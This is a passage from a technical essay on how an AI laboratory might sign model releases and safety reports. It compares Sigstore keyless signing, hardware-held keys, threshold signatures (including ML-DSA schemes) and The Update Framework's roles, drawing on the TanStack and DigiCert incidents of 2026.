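The proof of identity comes from OpenID Connect, the protocol behind "log in with Google" buttons. An identity provider such as Google checks the login and issues an identity token, a short signed statement of who has logged in. Sigstore's *Overview* and Sigstore's *Threat Model* describe what follows:

1. The signing program makes a new key pair in memory. It never writes the signing key to disk.
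2. It obtains an identity token. A person logs in through Google, Microsoft or GitHub, while an automated workflow gets its token from the platform that runs it.
3. It sends the token and the new public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that binds the public key to the identity. Red Hat's *Keyless Signing* puts the key's useful life at a few minutes.
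4. Fulcio also enters the certificate in a public log.
5. The program signs the release manifest or safety report with the new key.
6. It sends the document's hash, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, a second public log, and obtains proof of the time.
7. It destroys the signing key and saves everything else beside the model.

PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, accepts attestations signed with short-lived keys tied to an identity. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* explains that these attestations prove access to an identity at the time someone built the package, rather than access to a key, as ordinary signatures do.

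### Why a signature outlives its certificate

Suppose the example laboratory signs its March report at 14:02 on 1 March, with a certificate valid from 14:00 to 14:10. Where ordinary software would reject the expired certificate in July, a Sigstore client asks whether it was valid when the laboratory signed. For a document *m*, a signature σ and a proven signing time *t*, it accepts if:

- Fulcio issued the certificate, and it contains the identity and identity provider the reader expects
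- Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ) = accept, where *pk* is the public key in the certificate
- 14:00 ≤ *t* ≤ 14:10 on 1 March
- both logs contain the relevant entry

These conditions don't depend on when the reader runs the check, so the result is the same in April and ten years later, as long as the cryptographic algorithms remain secure and the reader has the right keys for Fulcio, the logs and the timestamp authority.

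A thief who takes over the workflow on 15 June can only get a new certificate that starts that day, so the proven time would expose a backdated report, as it does with ordinary timestamps.

Erasing the key also matters less than it does for evolving keys. Someone who found the March key in an old memory snapshot would still need a timestamp from those ten minutes on 1 March, and so would a laboratory that had secretly kept the key to improve the report later.

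All of this depends on the proof of time, which was weak in the first version of Rekor. The time came from the log's own clock and was not part of the hash tree, so the operator could change it later without detection, according to Sigstore's *Timestamps*. Sigstore's *Security model*, last edited in 2022, claimed that nobody could tamper with the timestamps afterwards. In the second version, a separate RFC 3161 timestamp authority supplies the time.

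The reader's software must also require a signed time. OSV's *sigstore has insufficient validation of integration timestamp during verification* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that versions of Sigstore's Python library after 2.0.0 and before 3.6.0 accepted an unsigned time when a file in one of the newer bundle formats had no signed one. In principle, someone who had kept an expired key could have reused it by writing in a time when it was still valid. OSV rates the severity as low.

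Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks a signer's identity token while the provider's public key is still available and issues a certificate that can be verified years later. In a preprint, Yan-Cheng Chang proposed publishing the token itself and dropping the certificate authority. Sigstore replied that identity providers often change the keys behind their tokens and may remove the old public keys. A reader in ten years might then have no way to check the token. Tokens can also contain private details, such as a postal address.

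### Where the long-term secrets went

In a "keyless" system, the signer doesn't have to store a long-lived key, but other organisations still keep long-lived secrets. The table, based on Sigstore's threat model, shows what an attacker could do after taking over each part of the system.

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's account or workflow | Sign anything under that identity | The log lists the signatures, and the identity provider may be able to restore the account |
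| The identity provider | Sign as any of its users | The log lists the signatures |
| Fulcio | Issue certificates for any identity at any provider | The log lists the certificates, and Sigstore can revoke Fulcio's key |
| Rekor, first version | Make a late signature look timely, or deny that a genuine entry exists | Monitors can detect missing entries and conflicting versions of the log |
| Sigstore's root keys | Replace every other Sigstore key | Monitors may notice, but Sigstore cannot recover without the root keys |

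Verifiers use the root keys to confirm which keys belong to Fulcio and the logs. Five people from different companies and universities each hold one root key offline, and three of them must approve any change to the main keys. If someone steals Fulcio's key, the holders can revoke it from the time of the theft, so earlier signatures still count. This applies the acceptance rule, with its date *T*, to the issuer instead of the laboratory.

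The laboratory's own account has no such arrangement. If that account is stolen, Sigstore leaves recovery to the identity provider. Sigstore recommends a second login factor for every account that signs, but individual signers have to set it up themselves. Fulcio doesn't monitor the certificate log for its users, so the laboratory has to check the log for certificates it never requested.

### The TanStack attack

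On 11 May 2026, attackers obtained an identity of this kind from TanStack, an open-source project that publishes JavaScript libraries through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. TanStack's releases came with provenance, a signed record of the workflow and source code behind each package. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). They got their code into TanStack's genuine release workflow and used the workflow's identity, without stealing an npm password or any long-lived credential.

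The malicious packages carried valid provenance that gave the correct repository, workflow and branch. SLSA, the project behind a widely used standard for build security, acknowledges that nobody could distinguish this provenance from that of legitimate releases. A user who checked for exactly the right identity would have accepted the malware.

The malware collected credentials from the machines that installed it and used them to infect other projects' packages, more than 170 in all by SLSA's count. Some were software development kits published under Mistral AI's name, the libraries that customers' programs use to call the French developer's models. Mistral (2026) found that a developer's infected device was involved and that its infrastructure was unaffected. The malicious npm versions were online from 22:45 UTC to 01:53 the next morning, according to GitLab's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7* (2026),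 but they pointed to a missing file and could not run. An infected version on PyPI worked and collected credentials on Linux machines. Mistral's advisory does not report whether any of these packages had valid provenance.

The same attack affected Mistral and OpenAI, and led to new app-signing certificates at OpenAI. Both cases began on employees' devices. A laboratory can therefore be exposed through a library it doesn't maintain, even if its own release workflow is sound.

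### What SLSA requires of a build service

Several reports described TanStack's provenance as meeting SLSA's Build Level 3, the highest level in the standard's build track. SLSA replied that npm's provenance meets only Level 2. SLSA's *Build* defines the levels as follows:

- **Level 1:** The developer supplies provenance, which may be unsigned and is trivial to forge.
- **Level 2:** A hosted build service generates and signs the provenance, which protects the package from changes after the build.
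- **Level 3:** The service also prevents builds from influencing each other, and keeps signing secrets out of reach of the steps that its users write.

TanStack's build service failed both Level 3 requirements. An earlier run had influenced the release run, and code inside the release run could reach the signing identity. SLSA argues that a Level 3 service would have blocked this attack, which seems right. But Level 3 does not make the build's contents safe. If a developer approves malicious source code, an isolated service will still build it and sign accurate provenance for it.

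As SLSA acknowledges, provenance records which service built a package, from what source and with what settings, but cannot show that the developer intended the code that ran. Once an attacker's code runs inside a trusted workflow, the provenance can be accurate even though the package is malicious, and no rule about provenance will catch this. SLSA also doesn't cover the unsafe workflow setting that let the attackers in.

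A developer can reach Level 3 by moving the signing decision out of the build. OWASP's conference slides, *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, propose a signing service that the build can't influence. SignPath, which sells such a service, keeps the signing key on its own system, away from its customers' build steps. On GitHub, developers currently have to call someone else's shared workflow, which means trusting whoever controls it. TanStack's attackers only needed the workflow's identity, so keyless signing does leave something to steal, contrary to the OWASP slides' claim that it leaves "nothing to steal, everything to audit".

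For the example laboratory, isolation would mean that training and evaluation code can't use the identity that signs the safety report. Otherwise, anyone who can change a test script could also sign a false result.

SLSA also suggests that independent parties rebuild a package from source on their own machines and compare the results. This is much harder for models. A second training run may cost as much as the first, and small differences in the order of calculations can produce different weights, so a mismatch would prove little.

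### What the log did for TanStack

The log did not prevent the attack. Sigstore accepted the attackers' signatures because they came with a valid identity.

The log doesn't appear to have been how the attack was discovered either. InfoQ reports that outside researchers found the malicious packages within about 20 minutes, and that TanStack learned of them from the researchers, not from its own monitoring. A program checking the log for unfamiliar identities would have missed the packages because they were signed under the expected identity. To catch them, it would have needed a list of the releases TanStack meant to publish, and even then a daily check might have found them many hours after the researchers did.

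SLSA points to a different signal, which is that both workflow runs that published the malware failed. It says an alert for packages published by a failed run could have cut the exposure by hours. The researchers needed only about 20 minutes to find the malware, so any saving of hours would have to come from faster removal afterwards. The signal also depended on luck. TanStack acknowledges that the attack could have gone unnoticed for far longer if the malware hadn't accidentally broken the tests.

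The log is more useful for cleaning up. It contains a dated entry for every signature that a careful client will accept, so the owner of a misused identity can find all the forgeries and publish their hashes. Sigstore's advice is to "revoke artifacts, not keys", so users block the malicious files and keep trusting the identity.

Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced that the new version of the log has no search index, so the owner has to run a monitor over the entries to find the forgeries. No one can delete a false entry, a problem that was the starting point for a talk at KubeCon + CloudNativeCon (2025). The forged signatures will still verify for any user whose software lacks the list of blocked hashes.

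A laboratory can also regain sole control of a stolen identity, which it cannot do with a copied key. Suppose a thief controls the example laboratory's workflow from 10 June until the laboratory shuts them out on 1 July. Users can reject every signature proven to date from those three weeks and accept later ones, without a new public key. Sigstore leaves such rules to each user's policy, so the laboratory must publish the dates and users must add them to their software.

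### When the issuer makes the mistake

Fulcio worked correctly in the TanStack attack, since the token it received was genuine. DigiCert's support desk incident in April 2026 was the issuer's failure. The attacker could use a support analyst's computer to see initialization codes for certificates that customers had ordered but not yet collected. SecurityWeek reports that one of these codes and an approved order were enough to obtain the certificate.

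DigiCert revoked 60 certificates and tied 27 of them to the attacker, Help Net Security reports. It revoked the other 33 as a precaution because it couldn't confirm that its customers controlled them. Outsiders found 11 of the 27 on malware, and DigiCert's own investigation found the other 16.

DigiCert revoked the certificates within 24 hours of identifying them, but took longer to identify them. According to the company's incident report, as summarised in *DigiCert Misissuance via Support-Channel Compromise (Mozilla Bug 2033170)* (NewMaxx, 2026), complaints about misused certificates began on 5 April, and DigiCert handled them as routine abuse reports until 14 April. The company had already investigated one infected computer and closed the case, and it called itself lucky that a researcher's report helped it find the second.

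It dated each revocation back to the day it had issued the certificate. This sets *T* in the acceptance rule to the issue date, so no timestamp can make a signature valid. That is the right choice for the attacker's 27 certificates, because the named customers had never used them. For the 33 others, the same choice would also invalidate any honest signatures.

These were conventional code-signing certificates, and shorter lifetimes would have helped only partly. The attacker couldn't have stockpiled certificates for later use, but could have fetched new ones throughout the almost two weeks that the second computer went unnoticed. A public log might not have alerted the customers either, because they had ordered certificates and new entries under their names would have looked normal.

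A similar failure at Fulcio could be worse in one respect, because someone who controlled Fulcio could issue certificates in the name of any person or workflow, while DigiCert's attacker could impersonate only customers with pending orders. A laboratory that distributes its own public key without a certificate authority doesn't face this risk.

### Compared with a long-lived key in hardware

A large developer's main alternative is to keep one signing key for years in a hardware security module. The table compares the two.

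| | Short-lived key with Sigstore | Long-lived key in a hardware module |
|---|---|---|
| What an intruder needs | Control of the login or workflow | Permission to use the module |
| Use of a copied key | Ends within minutes | Continues until every user rejects the key |
| Needed to sign | Identity provider, Fulcio, timestamp authority and log | The module |
| Needed to verify offline | Saved proofs and a copy of Sigstore's public keys | The developer's public key |
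| What the public learns | Identity, document hash and time of each signature | Nothing before publication |
| Outsiders able to forge | Identity provider or Fulcio, if dishonest or compromised | None, if the module is sound |

**Exposure time.** A short-lived key is clearly better than a long-lived one if someone copies it, but a good hardware module makes copying the long-lived key very difficult. An intruder who can only ask the module to sign loses that ability when the developer closes the way in, as does an intruder in a workflow. Unlike Sigstore signatures, however, the module's signatures have no proven date, so the developer can't show which ones came before the intrusion.

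That advantage comes more from the timestamp and the log than from the key's short life. A developer with a hardware module can also timestamp and log its signatures. The two designs would then protect old signatures about equally well, provided users require both proofs. Sigstore's practical benefit is that its clients require them by default.

A developer who signs with Sigstore depends on several outside services being available at release. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes a tool that will not sign for Sigstore's new log unless it has a timestamp authority. This is the safe choice, but an outage at the authority then delays the release. Sigstore also plans to replace the log each year and freeze the old one, so developers have to keep their software current. A hardware module, by contrast, works without an internet connection, which would suit a laboratory that isolates the machines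 holding its weights.

The outside parties may be competitors as well as suppliers. Public Sigstore's standard logins are Google, Microsoft and GitHub, which Microsoft owns. A laboratory that uses one of them trusts that company not to issue false tokens in the laboratory's name. Nothing suggests that any provider has done so, and the public log would probably expose it, but some laboratories may reasonably object to relying on a competitor.

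**Offline verification.** Users can verify both kinds of signature offline. For Sigstore, the new log returns its inclusion proof at signing, and the signer is expected to save it beside the file. Users also need an up-to-date copy of Sigstore's public keys, and a user who is offline for years won't learn if the holders of the root keys revoke one of these public keys. Someone who relies on a developer's long-lived key may likewise not learn of its theft, but has only one key to track.

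Besides hashes, Sigstore's logs permanently record certificates, each containing an email address or workflow name that could identify an employee or an internal project. The Sigstore project acknowledges that public metadata is undesirable for highly sensitive files and lets signers use a timestamp authority instead of Rekor, but public Fulcio still publishes the certificate. To hide the identity as well, a laboratory would have to run its own copy of Sigstore.

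A laboratory that runs a private copy would control the identity provider, the certificate authority and the log, so it would again be vouching for itself. An outside timestamp authority would at least provide independent evidence of when signatures were made. Users also have to be careful when adding the private copy to their software. In NVIDIA's tool, adding a private set of trusted keys doesn't remove the public set, so a signature made under either set will pass unless the user also specifies the expected signer.

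Short-lived keys make the most sense when many automated jobs sign many files, because nobody has to guard a key on each machine and one forgotten copy can't undermine years of signatures. Sigstore recommends them as the default for every machine-learning pipeline. The developer still has to isolate the signing identity from the jobs themselves and watch the log to avoid repeating TanStack's experience.

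A hardware key suits a developer that publishes a few important releases a year and can closely control access to the module holding the key. Users need only one public key to check the signatures, and no identity provider can sign in the developer's place. NVIDIA already asks users to trust a fixed signer, whose certificate they can download. McCann (2026), in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, adds that long-lived keys can identify the registry that distributed a file, which a Sigstore signature doesn't reveal. But McCann's design assumes that nobody obtains the keys, and relies on hardware modules and key rotation to deal with theft.

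For a published safety report, the hardware key looks preferable if the laboratory always adds an outside timestamp and a log entry. The laboratory signs such reports rarely enough that people can supervise each signature, and readers may need to verify the reports long after today's login services have changed. Without the timestamp and the log entry, Sigstore is the safer choice, because one misuse of the hardware key would cast doubt on every report signed with it.

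## Sharing the power to sign

A program gets a signature from a hardware security module by logging in and sending the hash of a document, while the key stays inside the device. If the example laboratory had kept its signing key in a sound module, the thief of 10 June could not have copied the key.

The thief could still have used the key. A module that receives only a hash cannot check whether a safety report is true, and it signs for any caller with the right credentials, including someone who has taken over the release server.

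The key can also leak by accident, as happened with eMudhra's export script, and flaws in how a device runs the signature algorithm could expose it too. *Exploiting noisy single-bit leakage in ML-DSA* (Bashiri, Geuenich and Mittmann, 2026) warns that an attacker who collects many signatures can recover the key from one noisy bit of information about the random mask behind each signature. The paper covers ML-DSA implementations in general, but any module that signs with ML-DSA contains one.

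The laboratory can make stolen credentials less useful by requiring several people to agree to each signature.

### Three ways to require several people

Suppose any three of five people must approve each safety report. The laboratory could arrange this with an approval rule, separate signatures or a threshold signature.

With an approval rule, one module holds one key and signs only after software has checked three approvals. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) describes this as existing practice at companies that hold digital assets for clients. With separate signatures, each of the five signers has a personal key, and the reader's software counts the valid signatures. With a threshold signature, the five signers hold shares of a single key, and any three can together produce one ordinary signature.

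| | Approval rule | Separate signatures | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a whole key exists | In the module and any backups | With each person, but one key is not enough | Nowhere, if the holders create the shares jointly |
| What the reader's software checks | One signature against one public key | Three signatures against five public keys | One signature against one public key |
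| Can readers name the signers? | No | Yes | Usually not |
| Can the laboratory name them? | Yes, from the approval records | Yes | Only if the holders keep records |
| What a thief needs | The module's rule, or three approvers' keys | Three personal keys | Three shares |

An approval rule is the easiest to adopt because readers don't have to change anything. But as Porechna points out, anyone who compromises the rule software and the master key can bypass the approvers. A thief may only need to compromise an administrator who can lower the number of required approvals from three to one.

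Separate signatures have no such central point. They also suit safety statements because a reader can see, for example, that the head of evaluation signed and the head of security did not. Readers, however, need all five public keys and software that requires three signatures. If the software accepts a report after finding one valid signature, a thief can forge reports with one stolen key.

A threshold signature removes the central key and leaves readers' software unchanged, but it hides who signed.

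### Splitting a key into shares

Most threshold schemes rely on Shamir's secret sharing, which hides the key in a curve. This small example uses arithmetic modulo 17, which keeps only the remainder after division by 17. Real schemes do the same with far larger numbers.

The key is 11. A dealer picks two random numbers, here 3 and 5, and forms

*f*(*x*) = 11 + 3*x* + 5*x*² (mod 17)

Holder 1 receives *f*(1), holder 2 receives *f*(2), and so on:

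| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 2 | 3 | 14 | 1 | 15 |

Any three points determine the curve, and the key is its value at *x* = 0. Each participating holder *i* multiplies the share by λᵢ, the product of *j*/(*j* − *i*) over the other participants *j*. For holders 1, 2 and 3, the multipliers are 3, −3 and 1:

3·2 − 3·3 + 1·14 = 11

Holders 2, 3 and 4 have different multipliers and get 6·3 − 8·14 + 3·1 = −91, which is also 11 modulo 17.

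Two holders learn nothing about the key. For every possible key from 0 to 16, exactly one curve passes through their two points, so all 17 keys remain equally likely.

The dealer, however, knows the whole key. To avoid this, each of the five holders can choose a random number and deal shares of it to all the holders. The real key is the sum of the five numbers. Each holder adds up the shares they receive to get their share of the key, and nobody ever sees the whole key.

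### Signing without assembling the key

In Schnorr-type signatures, a family that includes Ed25519, the central calculation is *z* = *r* + *c*·*s*. Here *s* is the key, *r* is a random number used once (the nonce), and *c* is a hash that depends on the document. The formula is linear, so the holders can each compute a part. De Sclavis, Nardelli and Pedicini (2026), in *Thresholding Post-Quantum Signatures*, a survey of the field, describe the general pattern:

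1. Holders 1, 2 and 3 read the document and pick random numbers, say 5, 9 and 1, which add up to *r* = 15. They exchange values that commit them to these numbers without revealing them.
2. Each holder hashes those values together with the document and gets the same challenge, say *c* = 4.
3. Each holder sends *z*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ + *c*·λᵢ·*s*ᵢ, where *s*ᵢ is the holder's share. Modulo 17, the three answers are 12, 7 and 6.
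4. Anyone can add them: 12 + 7 + 6 = 25, which is 8 modulo 17.

Someone with the whole key would have computed 15 + 4·11 = 59, which also reduces to 8. The holders never put the key together, yet the reader's software can't distinguish their result from this one.

The protection depends on the reading in step 1. If holders approve whatever hash the release server sends them, an intruder on that server can collect three approvals as easily as one.

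### Renewing the shares

A patient thief could steal holder 1's share in March, holder 2's in June and holder 3's in September. The holders can prevent this by regularly adding a new random curve that is zero at *x* = 0. Each of them contributes part of it, so nobody knows the whole curve. If the new curve is 4*x* + *x*², the shares change as follows:

| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
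| Old share | 2 | 3 | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| New share | 7 | 15 | 1 | 16 | 9 |

Holders 1, 2 and 3 now compute 3·7 − 3·15 + 1·1 = −23, which is still 11 modulo 17. A thief who combines holder 1's old share with the new shares of holders 2 and 3 gets the wrong key, because 3·2 − 3·15 + 1·1 = −38, which is 13 modulo 17.

After a renewal the thief has to start again, but the public key stays the same, so the laboratory doesn't have to tell readers anything. The holders have to erase their old shares, which raises the same difficulties as erasure does for evolving keys. Separate signatures have no equivalent of renewal. As Porechna notes, a stolen personal key remains useful until the laboratory replaces the matching public key.

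### What independence is worth

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each of the five holders over some period, and the five outcomes are independent. The chance of compromising at least three is

10·0.05³·0.95² + 5·0.05⁴·0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

or about 0.12%. With one key and one holder it would be 5%, so sharing the key cuts the risk by a factor of about 43.

Most of that gain can disappear if a single failure can compromise several holders. All five may use laptops built from the same disk image, report to the same administrator, or run signing software that depends on the same outside library. If each holder's total risk stays at 5% but one percentage point of it comes from a shared cause that compromises everyone at once, the chance of losing at least three shares rises to about 1.06%, nine times the figure for independent holders. If the whole 5% comes from the shared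 cause, the chance is 5%, the same as with a single holder.

At both OpenAI and DigiCert, a single attack infected two machines. Giving the holders different operating systems, administrators and signing programs would probably protect the laboratory more than adding a sixth and seventh holder with the same kind of laptop.

A higher threshold also makes theft harder, but it makes the laboratory more likely to be unable to sign. The next table keeps the 5% chance of compromise and adds a 10% chance that each holder is unavailable on a given day, again independently of the others.

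| Holders needed | Chance a thief can sign | Chance the laboratory cannot sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Three of five is a reasonable balance given these numbers. A safety report can usually wait a day for a missing holder, which favours a high threshold, but an urgent correction can't. Permanent losses are worse, because if three of the five shares are gone for good, nobody can use the key again and the laboratory has to distribute a new public key, although its old signatures still verify.

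### Threshold signing with ML-DSA

Threshold schemes for Ed25519 and similar signatures are efficient, but the quantum-resistant ML-DSA is much harder to share.

An ML-DSA signature also contains an answer of the form *z* = *y* + *c*·*s*, but the values are long lists of numbers, and the numbers in *z* have to be small. The signer tests each attempt and discards those that fail, partly because they could reveal something about the key. A signer working alone can do this with little extra work. When several holders share the key, none of them has all the values needed for the test, and the multipliers in Shamir's scheme can make their partial answers large.

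De Sclavis and colleagues sort the ways around this, and each has a price:

- **Adding a lot of noise** hides the key without the test, but makes the signature larger. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) puts it at about 17 kilobytes, roughly five times the standard size, so ordinary ML-DSA software can't verify it.
- **Splitting the key into many small pieces** keeps the multipliers small. The number of pieces grows very fast: a 3-of-5 group needs 10, but a 10-of-20 group needs 167,960.
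- **Running the test jointly on the shares** produces standard signatures for larger groups, but takes many rounds of messages.

Mithril, a small-pieces scheme based on *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA* (Celi, del Pino and colleagues, 2026), needs three rounds per attempt. Quorus, which runs the test jointly, needs 16 to 29 rounds. Both counts come from *TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026), which presents a scheme that needs two rounds for a group of any size.

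TALUS does most of the computation before there is a document to sign. One part of the test, which takes a lot of work for the holders to do jointly, checks whether the key could push a value across a rounding boundary. If the random *y* puts every value far enough from a boundary, no key could do so, and the holders can skip that part. At the middle security level, about 32% of random choices of *y* qualify, so the holders try about three in advance for each signature and keep one that qualifies.

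Kao and Chang measured about 0.7 milliseconds of computation to sign with a threshold of three, or 4.1 milliseconds including preparation. These figures exclude network delays because everything ran on one desktop computer, and they come from a simpler variant than the one the paper now specifies. Speed hardly matters when signing only a few safety reports a year.

A more important problem is that each TALUS signature reveals a little about the key. Kao and Chang describe an attack that recovers the key from about a billion public signatures. A second leak is more serious, so they require a new key after about 8,000 signatures at the lowest security level and 16,000 at the other two. Renewing the shares doesn't reset the count, because the key stays the same. At the two higher levels, a laboratory that signs 10,000 documents a year would need a new public key about every 20 months.

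Even below that limit, the guarantees are partly conjecture. Kao and Chang estimate that their best attack on the second leak would take about 2¹⁶⁰ steps, but at the two higher security levels they can prove only 2⁵⁸ and 2⁴⁹. For outsiders who see only signatures, their proof gives at least 112 bits of security at the limit, where *n* bits means roughly 2ⁿ steps. A threshold scheme is also supposed to withstand dishonest holders, but for two of them in a 3-of-5 group, Kao and Chang conjecture only about 43 bits, though they know of no attack that takes so few steps.

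TALUS also requires at least 2*t* − 1 holders for a threshold of *t*, so a five-person group can't require four members to sign. A faster, one-round version avoids this limit by having a protected processor handle the random values. Anyone who reads that processor's memory can calculate the whole key from a single signature, so the laboratory again has the single point of failure it wanted to remove.

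Researchers have already broken earlier versions of TALUS. *Key-Recovery Attacks on TALUS* (Niot, 2026) appeared in July, and *A Key-Recovery Attack on TALUS-MPC in TALUS v4* (Jo, 2026) followed in August. Kao and Chang credit Jo with finding that two groups of holders could be led to sign with the same random value. The small example shows how this reveals the key. With *r* = 15, the challenge 4 gives the answer 8, and the challenge 6 gives the answer 13. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves 2*s* = 5 modulo 17, so the key *s* is 11. The current version ties each random value to one group, which must use it only once and then erase it. Restoring a device from a backup could break that rule, as it could with hash-based one-time keys.

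No threshold version of ML-DSA is a standard yet. NIST has invited proposals, and *Mithril* (Niot, 2026), a talk at a NIST workshop in January, announced a plan to submit the scheme of the same name. Mithril looks like the better candidate for a group of five, since its problem with many pieces hardly arises at that size.

Other designs give up compatibility with ML-DSA for other benefits. For example, a holder who sends a bad partial answer can make signing fail, and the others may not be able to tell who did it. *LaTSEC* (Arzaki, Esgin and colleagues, 2026) lets anyone check each partial answer separately, in 1.3 milliseconds. But the scheme relies on a trusted dealer, and its signatures are about 43 kilobytes. It also needs a large share of the holders to be available. With 60 holders, at least 46 must take part to sign, even though the scheme withstands only 6 dishonest ones.

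### An approval rule with a shared secret

The laboratory can have ML-DSA signatures and group approval without waiting for these schemes if it leaves the signing key whole and shares the power to unlock it. Porechna's design does this by strengthening an approval rule. In the ordinary version, a thief with three approvers' keys satisfies the rule. Here each approver also holds shares of secret numbers, and the module demands proof of both:

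1. The five approvers jointly create two secret numbers *k*₁ and *k*₂ for each future signature, in the form of Shamir shares. The module stores only commitments, against which it can later check the shares.
2. To approve a report, an approver computes a share of *k*₁·*x* + *k*₂, where *x* is a hash that depends on the report, and signs it with a personal key.
3. The module checks three personal signatures and three shares, combines the shares, and marks that pair of secret numbers as used.
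4. It then signs the report with the master key.

The personal keys can use any signature scheme, so the laboratory can change schemes by replacing keys, without redesigning the approval process. A thief who copies three personal keys but no shares can't unlock the module unless an approval has stalled halfway. Approving a report reveals the approver's shares for that signature, and a thief with enough of those approvers' keys could reuse the revealed shares for a different report. Porechna therefore advises freezing unfinished approvals after a theft.

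The second secret helps only if approvers store it separately from their personal key. If both were on one infected laptop, a thief could take both. The module also has to run custom software, and anyone who controls the module still controls the master key. Porechna has published a small demonstration program. The design is intended for digital assets, not AI releases.

### When holders sell their shares

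No arrangement of shares prevents misuse if three holders cooperate with a buyer. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large a penalty would deter them. It mainly studies groups that share a decryption key for blockchain transactions, but extends the argument to threshold signatures.

In their model, a group can sell its capability once, after which everyone knows and the sellers are out. Selling doesn't pay if the penalty is at least the value of every period in which the buyer can use what they sold. For a key that never changes, worth *v* per period, with each later period worth δ times the one before, the penalty has to be at least

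*v* + δ*v* + δ²*v* + … = *v*/(1 − δ)

In their illustration, the key is worth $50,000 per period and δ is 0.95. The required penalty is $1,000,000 if the key works forever, about $185,500 if it works for four periods, and $50,000 if it works for one. If three sellers split the penalty equally, each one's share is about $333,000 for the permanent key and $17,000 for the one-period key. A fixed penalty large enough for a weekly key can therefore be far too small for one that lasts for years.

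Two assumptions probably make the result too optimistic for safety documents. Lin and colleagues count only later periods, but a buyer of the laboratory's signing key can also backdate reports if readers don't require timestamps. They also assume that the sale becomes public. If it might not, the expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of catching the sellers, so a $500,000 fine with a 40% chance deters only as much as a certain fine of $200,000. Threshold signatures lower that chance because they don't show whose shares made the forgery. With separate signatures, a forged report names three people, although each could claim that their key was stolen.

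### The four tests for a shared key

These answers are for a 3-of-5 threshold signature without timestamps.

1. *Are signatures from before the theft still credible?* Yes, as long as the thief has no more than two shares from the same renewal period. With three, the thief can sign a report dated 1 March, and the genuine one is as doubtful as it would be with a single stolen key.
2. *What can a thief forge between the theft and its discovery?* Nothing with two shares, and any document with any date with three.
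3. *How does the signer recover?* After losing one or two shares, the holders renew them and keep the public key. After losing three, the laboratory needs a new key and has to reach every reader.
4. *Who must be trusted?* At least three of the five holders, the software they all run, and the dealer if there was one.

Timestamps fix the first answer here, as they do for a single key. A threshold scheme whose key also evolves could fix it without an outside party. In the acceptance rule, *T* becomes the time when the thief obtained the third share. That time may be hard to establish, because the laboratory has to investigate five people's devices, perhaps in several organisations. If it finds two thefts and can't rule out a third, it has the same choice OpenAI had in April 2026, and the cautious course is to treat the whole key as stolen.

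## Separate keys for separate jobs

In the shared-key design, a single key does every job, so a thief who collects three shares can sign everything the example laboratory signs. The Update Framework (TUF), a public specification for delivering software updates, gives each job its own keys. Work on it began in late 2009 and built on Thandy, the program that updated the Tor anonymity software. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) explains the reasoning. A key that signs automatically every day is easy to steal, so its theft should do little harm, while any key that could do great harm should stay offline and be used rarely.

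TUF was designed for programs, but it doesn't depend on what a file contains, so a laboratory could also use it for release manifests, evaluation reports and safety attestations.

### Genuine but out of date

Suppose the laboratory publishes a second release in May, with a new safety report, to fix a flaw in the March release. Someone who controls a download site can mislead customers without any of the laboratory's keys. In a rollback attack, the site gives a customer the March release after the customer has seen the May one. In a freeze attack, it keeps sending the same old response, so the customer never learns of the May release. In a mix-and-match attack, it combines files that were never available together, such as the March weights and the May safety report.

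An ordinary signature check accepts all of these, because the laboratory signed every file. A valid signature is evidence that a document is authentic, but not that it is current. If the laboratory withdraws its March safety attestation in May, the signature will still verify.

The Update Framework's *Security* treats freshness as a separate requirement. Samuel and colleagues surveyed the update systems of 2010 and found that none used signed files to show how recent their information was. Most relied on a secure connection to the server, and several had no protection.

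### The four roles

Each role in TUF has one or more keys and a threshold, the number of those keys that must sign. Each key produces its own signature rather than contributing to a single threshold signature.

| Role | What its holders sign | How long a file lasts | Key storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys and thresholds of all four roles, including root itself | A year or more | Offline |
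| Targets | The hash and length of every available file, and any delegations | About as long as the usual gap between releases | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets list | Slightly longer than the gap between changes to those lists | Offline if possible, often automated |
| Timestamp | The hash and version of the latest snapshot file | A few days | Online |

The targets role can delegate part of its work to other keys. For example, one team's key can cover a single folder. Each delegated role signs its own list of files. The snapshot role, which Samuel and colleagues called the release role, records which versions of all these lists belong together.

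The timestamp role signs a file that identifies, for the user's software (the client), which snapshot was the latest when the file was signed. Unlike a timestamp authority, it doesn't date signatures. The timestamp key has to be online because it re-signs the file often. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* gives this as one reason for having a separate snapshot role, whose keys can then stay offline.

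The root file can stay valid much longer because it rarely changes, and Samuel and colleagues consider several years reasonable for some projects. A Thomson Reuters status page (2026) shows a typical pattern. On 9 June, the timestamp and snapshot files were due to expire within nine days, and the root and targets files in about a year.

### What a thief gains from each role

Samuel and colleagues worked out what a thief could do with each role's keys, assuming the thief has enough of them to meet the threshold and can control what the client downloads.

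| Roles the thief controls | Install false files | Mix releases | Hide newer releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | No | Until another role's file expires |
| Snapshot, targets or both | No | No | No |
| Timestamp and targets | No | No | Until another role's file expires |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | Yes | Until the targets or root file expires |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | Yes | Until the root file expires |
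| Root | Yes | Yes | Yes, with no time limit |

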